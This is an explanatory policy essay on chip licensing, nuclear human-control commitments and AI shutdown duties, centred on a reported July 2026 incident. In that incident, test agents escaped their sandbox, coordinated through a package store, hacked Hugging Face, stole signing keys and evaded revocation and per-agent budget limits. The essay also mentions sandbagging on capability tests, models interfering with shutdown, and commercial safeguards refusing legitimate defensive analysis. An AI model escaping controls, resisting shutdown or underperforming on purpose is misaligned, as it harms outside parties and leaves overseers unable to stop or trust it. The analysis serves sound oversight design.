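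The most ambitious proposal came from work commissioned by ARIA and based on an idea of Dalrymple's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. It would sit between the chip and the outside world and read all data passing in either direction. It could check licenses and enforce rules, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model. It could also block the chip if its own firmware had not been updated for, say, three months.

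A companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes a version built around an interlock and discusses reusing the network interface controller, which connects a machine to its network. Placing the gate there makes sense because a large training run needs many chips to exchange data constantly. This placement comes close to meeting the fifth test for a strong-link analogue, that no path should lead around the gate, as long as the enclosure is intact.

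If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secret keys inside. It could also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the chip. This resembles a weak link, except that the enclosure has to detect the tampering first, and an intelligent opponent will look for a way to tamper that it does not detect.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to use simpler rules than would be ideal.

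### What companies have built

Many of the parts needed for licensing on AI chips already exist. According to Petrie, Nvidia's documentation for its H100 AI chip describes signed firmware and protection against reverting to older versions. He infers that the chip also has the protected memory that licensing requires, though perhaps not much of it. In 2024 he estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months, and a more robust version about six. At the end of 2026, no AI chip on the market appears to include a regulator's license check.

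Nvidia's closest product to a hardware authorization gate is Fleet Intelligence, which checks where chips are but does not license them. It estimates location partly from communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use it.

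Such delays can support a real first-principles claim. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's message after a time *t*, its distance from the server is at most

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away, whatever network lies between them. A slow answer proves nothing, because the network may simply be busy. The argument also assumes that the answer came from that particular chip, so it depends on the chip keeping its own private key secret.

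### Chip-security bills in late 2026

The main American bill, the Chip Security Act, is also about location. It would require exported AI chips to carry a security mechanism that lets officials verify whether someone has diverted the chips illegally. Members introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

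The Commerce Department could choose among several methods. A draft posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) lists audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that all the chips are accounted for, and location checks through a trusted server. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls only for "periodic" audits and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The point about audits is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

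None of these methods would stop a chip from running. The bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft even prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has designed chips himself, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond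 to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for operators who cooperate.

Supporters hope to pass the bill as part of the annual defense authorization act. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act by mid-October. The Senate version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a scandal in November over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company facing smuggling allegations, increased support for chip restrictions, and that lawmakers circulated revised language. Congress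 was still considering the bills on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect.

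### Objections to chip licensing

Soldiers guard a nuclear weapon, but the owner of a licensed chip keeps it in their own building and may be the person the gate is meant to stop. Petrie accepts that his firmware design is open to physical attack, but argues that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so an attack matters most if it is easy to repeat. If a specialist needs a day to defeat one chip, defeating ten thousand would take one specialist 27 years, or 100 specialists 100 days. By this reasoning, licensing should stop most smugglers and companies, but a determined government could still get past it.

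A flaw in the firmware could take much less effort to exploit. If the manufacturer signs one faulty version, attackers can exploit it indefinitely on any chip that hasn't been updated. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Required updates, like those in the guarantee processor, would reduce how long such a flaw remains usable. A mathematical proof that the license checker meets its specification could also help. A proof like seL4's seems realistic because the checker can be small and "Do not compute without a valid license" is a much clearer specification than "do not give harmful advice". But such a proof doesn't cover the hardware, which a physical attacker would target.

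Secret keys are another weakness, because anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue licenses. Petrie suggests that several regulators share the job. If two of three have to sign, and each key leaks with independent probability *p*, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 3*p*², or three in 10,000 when *p* is 1 percent. But someone with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that contains a different public key or no license check. Requiring several regulators to sign does not prevent that, so the manufacturer's key needs at least as much protection as theirs.

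Existing chips are harder to deal with. A firmware update could reach chips already in use, but only if their owners install it. Petrie would make the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases, which might persuade a large cloud company but not a smuggler. Designs that need new hardware cannot cover old chips. Supporters can reply that old chips matter less as developers move to newer ones, but a large enough stock could still be used for dangerous work for years.

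Whoever issues licenses can abuse that power. A government could refuse renewals to a rival country's hospitals, and a failed license server could cut off honest users. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from chip manufacturers because of their conflicts of interest, and would let chips store several licenses to avoid interruptions. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design for inspection and let a group of states control the rules. They would also make it impossible to trigger the tamper response remotely.

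If control is shared so that six of nine states must approve each license, no group of fewer than six can open the gate, but any four can keep everyone's chips shut down. This is a form of the always/never problem. Requiring more signatures makes unauthorized use harder, but it also lets a smaller group block legitimate use.

The last objection is that a license authorizes computation regardless of its purpose. A clock cycle counts the same whether the chip is forecasting the weather or helping to design a pathogen. A regulator can ask the owner what the chip is used for, but must then trust the answer or investigate it.

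The guarantee processor is a partial answer because it can examine the work. A limit on training computation would be much like an agent's spending limit, since the gate can count both. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. Even a perfect test would not show how someone later intends to use the model.

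### Human approval for nuclear use

American nuclear weapons have authorization gates besides the strong link. The president uses a code to prove his identity, and launch crews check that an order is authentic. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming without the right code. These gates are built on the assumption that a person starts the process, and governments have begun to state that assumption explicitly.

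In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, and there are no inspections to verify them.

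The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the authentication of orders and the need for positive human action to carry out the president's decisions. The provision sets no penalty and requires no particular device. A 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In long-standing American practice, the president alone can order nuclear use, so nobody else has to agree that the reasons are good.

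The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could therefore say they had kept their word if software decided which warnings reached the president, as long as a human gave the order. The 2022 review also covers actions critical to informing that decision, so it seems to require a person somewhere in the handling of the warnings.

Computerized warning systems have indicated nuclear attacks that were not happening. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked satellite and radar data and found no attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that several American missiles had been launched, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

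If a leader had believed either warning and ordered a launch, the authorization gates would have worked as designed. The codes would have been genuine, and the strong links would have opened to an intentional signal. A gate that confirms a person's approval cannot check whether the information behind that approval was true.

AI could make it harder to notice errors such as a training exercise appearing on a live screen. The exercise would conflict with what the radars show, but a language model that summarizes all the sources may leave out the disagreement. With only minutes to decide, a president would probably read little beyond the summary.

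Separate sources matter because two independent warnings are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is about one in 1,000. If a second system with the same error rates also reports an attack, and the two fail independently, the chance rises to about one half. If both reports pass through the same AI model and the false alarm comes from that model, the second report adds almost nothing.

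The United States already seeks to confirm missile warnings with two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. Keeping AI out of at least one of these channels, and letting officers see that channel's data directly, would preserve much of the protection against false alarms. AI might also help by spotting false alarms that tired officers miss, if people can check its reasons against the original data in time. Leveson's stricter solution is to prohibit AI in command systems. That would remove one source of false information, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened without AI.

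## Full-shutdown duties and data-center kill switches

Lawmakers have mostly considered rules that let an AI system run freely but require that its developer be able to stop it. This is the opposite of a licensed chip, which does nothing until someone approves its work, and of a strong link, which blocks until people signal it to open. A kill switch therefore protects people only if someone notices the danger and gets the command through in time.

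### The legal texts

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping all training of a covered model and all operation of the covered models and derivatives that the developer controls. Developers would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The law firm Pillsbury says the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some models that others had fine-tuned from them.

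The bill set no time limit for "promptly". It would have required developers to describe in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model.

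Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes him as warning of a "false sense of security", because the bill covered only large, expensive models and ignored smaller, specialized ones. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting. Both objections apply to the shutdown duty, though neither is specifically about it. The bill would have required an off switch for a large model that drafts emails but not for a small one that controls a chemical plant.

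Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its duty to report serious incidents, but reports go to the state's emergency services office instead of the attorney general. Large developers must also publish a plan for responding to such incidents. The law dropped the full-shutdown duty, so each company can decide whether its plan includes a full shutdown.

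Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to December 2, 2027, for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

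The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in late 2026, contains no shutdown duty.

### From detection to confirmation

A shutdown takes five steps. Someone detects a problem, someone decides to act, a command reaches the right machines, the machines stop, and someone confirms that nothing is still running. An industrial trip completes the first four in seconds, because a pressure switch gives a clear reading and nobody has to decide whether to act. With an AI system, detection and decision can take days, and the system can keep acting until its machines stop.

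The first four steps all have to work. If each fails once in 100 times, independently of the others, the chance that the shutdown fails is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039

or about one in 25. To reach the one in a thousand that weapon designers want from a single subsystem, each step could fail no more than about once in 4,000 times. Engineers could perhaps show this for a circuit breaker. They have no way to show it for detection, because nobody has a list of the things an AI system might do wrong.

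### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. Many of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, so agents looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

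Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

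According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

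After Artifactory crashed on July 4, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and installed a fresh copy with one vulnerability fixed. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The agents were good at finding other vulnerabilities, and shortly after midnight they reached the internet again through the new copy. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why the message board was significant.

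Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of July 11. At about 01:30 the next morning, many of them stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them unexpectedly. If so, it was an accidental trial of a partial shutdown. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued for another day and a half, during which agents entered Hugging Face's private network and copied its source code.

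Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13. Its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it did not know which model had attacked it. It had detected the attack but did not know whom to ask to use a kill switch. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

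OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, almost six days after the last recovered action against Hugging Face. It concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI gives these times for that day, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
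| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | Agents create an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The responders needed five hours and 34 minutes to get from the alert to the first stop. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 900 actions in that time.

SB 1047's shutdown duty might have shortened those hours, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20. A shutdown on June 27 would have come two weeks before the break-in, but it would have helped only if OpenAI had also kept similar runs from starting again. The decision to restart on July 7 probably did the most harm, and a kill switch does not prevent restarts.

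These times come from OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were outside their scope.

### Power, credentials and copies

A circuit breaker can cut a server's power in a fraction of a second. But data centers have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails, so the breaker has to be between them and the servers. Operators also have to know which servers to cut off, unless they are willing to cut power to the whole building. The model's weights remain on the storage drives after a shutdown, so the model can be started again.

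Cutting the power also does not remove what the agents have left on other people's machines. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a script that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands. If OpenAI had turned off all its computers, no agent would have written new commands, but the script would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it.

A software command is far more practical than a breaker because it can stop one evaluation and leave everything else running. But it travels through systems that the agents may have taken over. On July 19, the agents had administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI doesn't report that they tried to block the shutdown, though they could perhaps have interfered with it. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in researchers' tests. The stop command should therefore have its own route,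 which no agent can reach.

Once someone knows about a credential, they can revoke it in seconds, even when the attacker's computers are out of reach. Hugging Face ended the attack this way. The agents kept running, however, and some noticed that their keys had stopped working and decided to wait.

Revoking credentials fails against an attacker who can make new ones. Many services accept any token with a valid digital signature, and on July 13 agents stole the key that signed Artifactory's tokens. They could then have signed a new token whenever a forged one was revoked. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again. Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent on July 13, the stolen key would have kept working until someone replaced it.

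Finding and removing every copy of a model is the slowest measure. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and its weights were locked away. On July 29, they found another saved version of the family, with little traffic, and shut that down too. The first report had been wrong for six days, even though the company was looking for its own model on its own computers.

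OpenAI moved the copies to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. This preserved evidence that deletion would have destroyed, but it also meant the outside investigators could not run the model to study its behavior.

### Permission that lapses

Engineers can make a system stop by default by giving it permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. Chip licenses work this way, and so does the pedal that a train driver must keep pressed. If each renewal lasts for a time *L*, the system stops no later than *L* after the last one, even if the network is down or someone has blocked the stop command. Stopping then requires no communication, but operators still need a way to detect danger, because a server that renews every permission automatically will keep a dangerous system running. Renewal has to depend on a check, such as a person's review or a recent report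 from a working monitor.

Shorter permissions stop a system sooner but cause more false stops. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason, such as a server fault. Hourly renewals would then cause about nine needless stops a year. Daily renewals would cause about one every three years, but a dangerous system could run for up to 24 hours after someone decides to stop it. Retrying before the deadline can prevent false stops from brief faults, but not from an outage that lasts longer than the permission.

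The July agents already had a permission of this kind, since each could do only a limited amount of work before its budget ran out. The agent that founded the main message board got around its limit by passing its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents. So a limit on each agent is not enough if agents can leave their work where others will find it. The permission has to cover the whole evaluation, and the shared storage needs to be cleared when the permission lapses.

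OpenAI is adopting part of this idea. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert. That would be a real improvement on June 27, when the agents were left running because of doubt, but both measures still depend on an alert being raised first.

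OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting it would be weak evidence that the monitoring will detect the next one.

### False alarms and the people who depend on a model

ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in 10,000, a run with 50,000 agents will produce about five false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Yet a needless pause in a research test wastes only time and computing power, so developers can reasonably stop a test on weak evidence.

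By contrast, customers used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on in a test without the usual safeguards. A full shutdown under SB 1047's definition would have cut off every customer OpenAI served with that model. A hospital that relied on it to check prescriptions would have lost that check without warning. The outside investigators would also have lost the model they used to analyze the agents' records. OpenAI stopped the evaluations instead, which was the better choice.

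The European requirement that a system halt "in a safe state" deals with this problem more directly than SB 1047's instruction to consider disruptions. For a hospital, a safe state means staff can do the work another way and have practiced it. Without that fallback, the people in charge of the kill switch have good reason to hesitate, which would make it fail.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot shut down those copies. SB 1047's shutdown requirement therefore covered only copies that the developer controls. In July, a copy outside the developer's control helped Hugging Face analyze an attack on its systems. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. An attacker could run the same model, and nobody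 else could shut down that copy either.

SB 1047 left the decision to shut down with the developer, who knows the system best but loses money when it stops. A government could order a shutdown without that conflict of interest, but it would usually learn of the danger later. It could also abuse the power, as it could with chip licenses, and so could anyone who stole the means to give the order.

It makes sense to let a single on-call engineer stop a research run, and to require several people to agree before cutting off public access. Restarting should be harder than stopping. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause work after an incident and who must approve restarting it.
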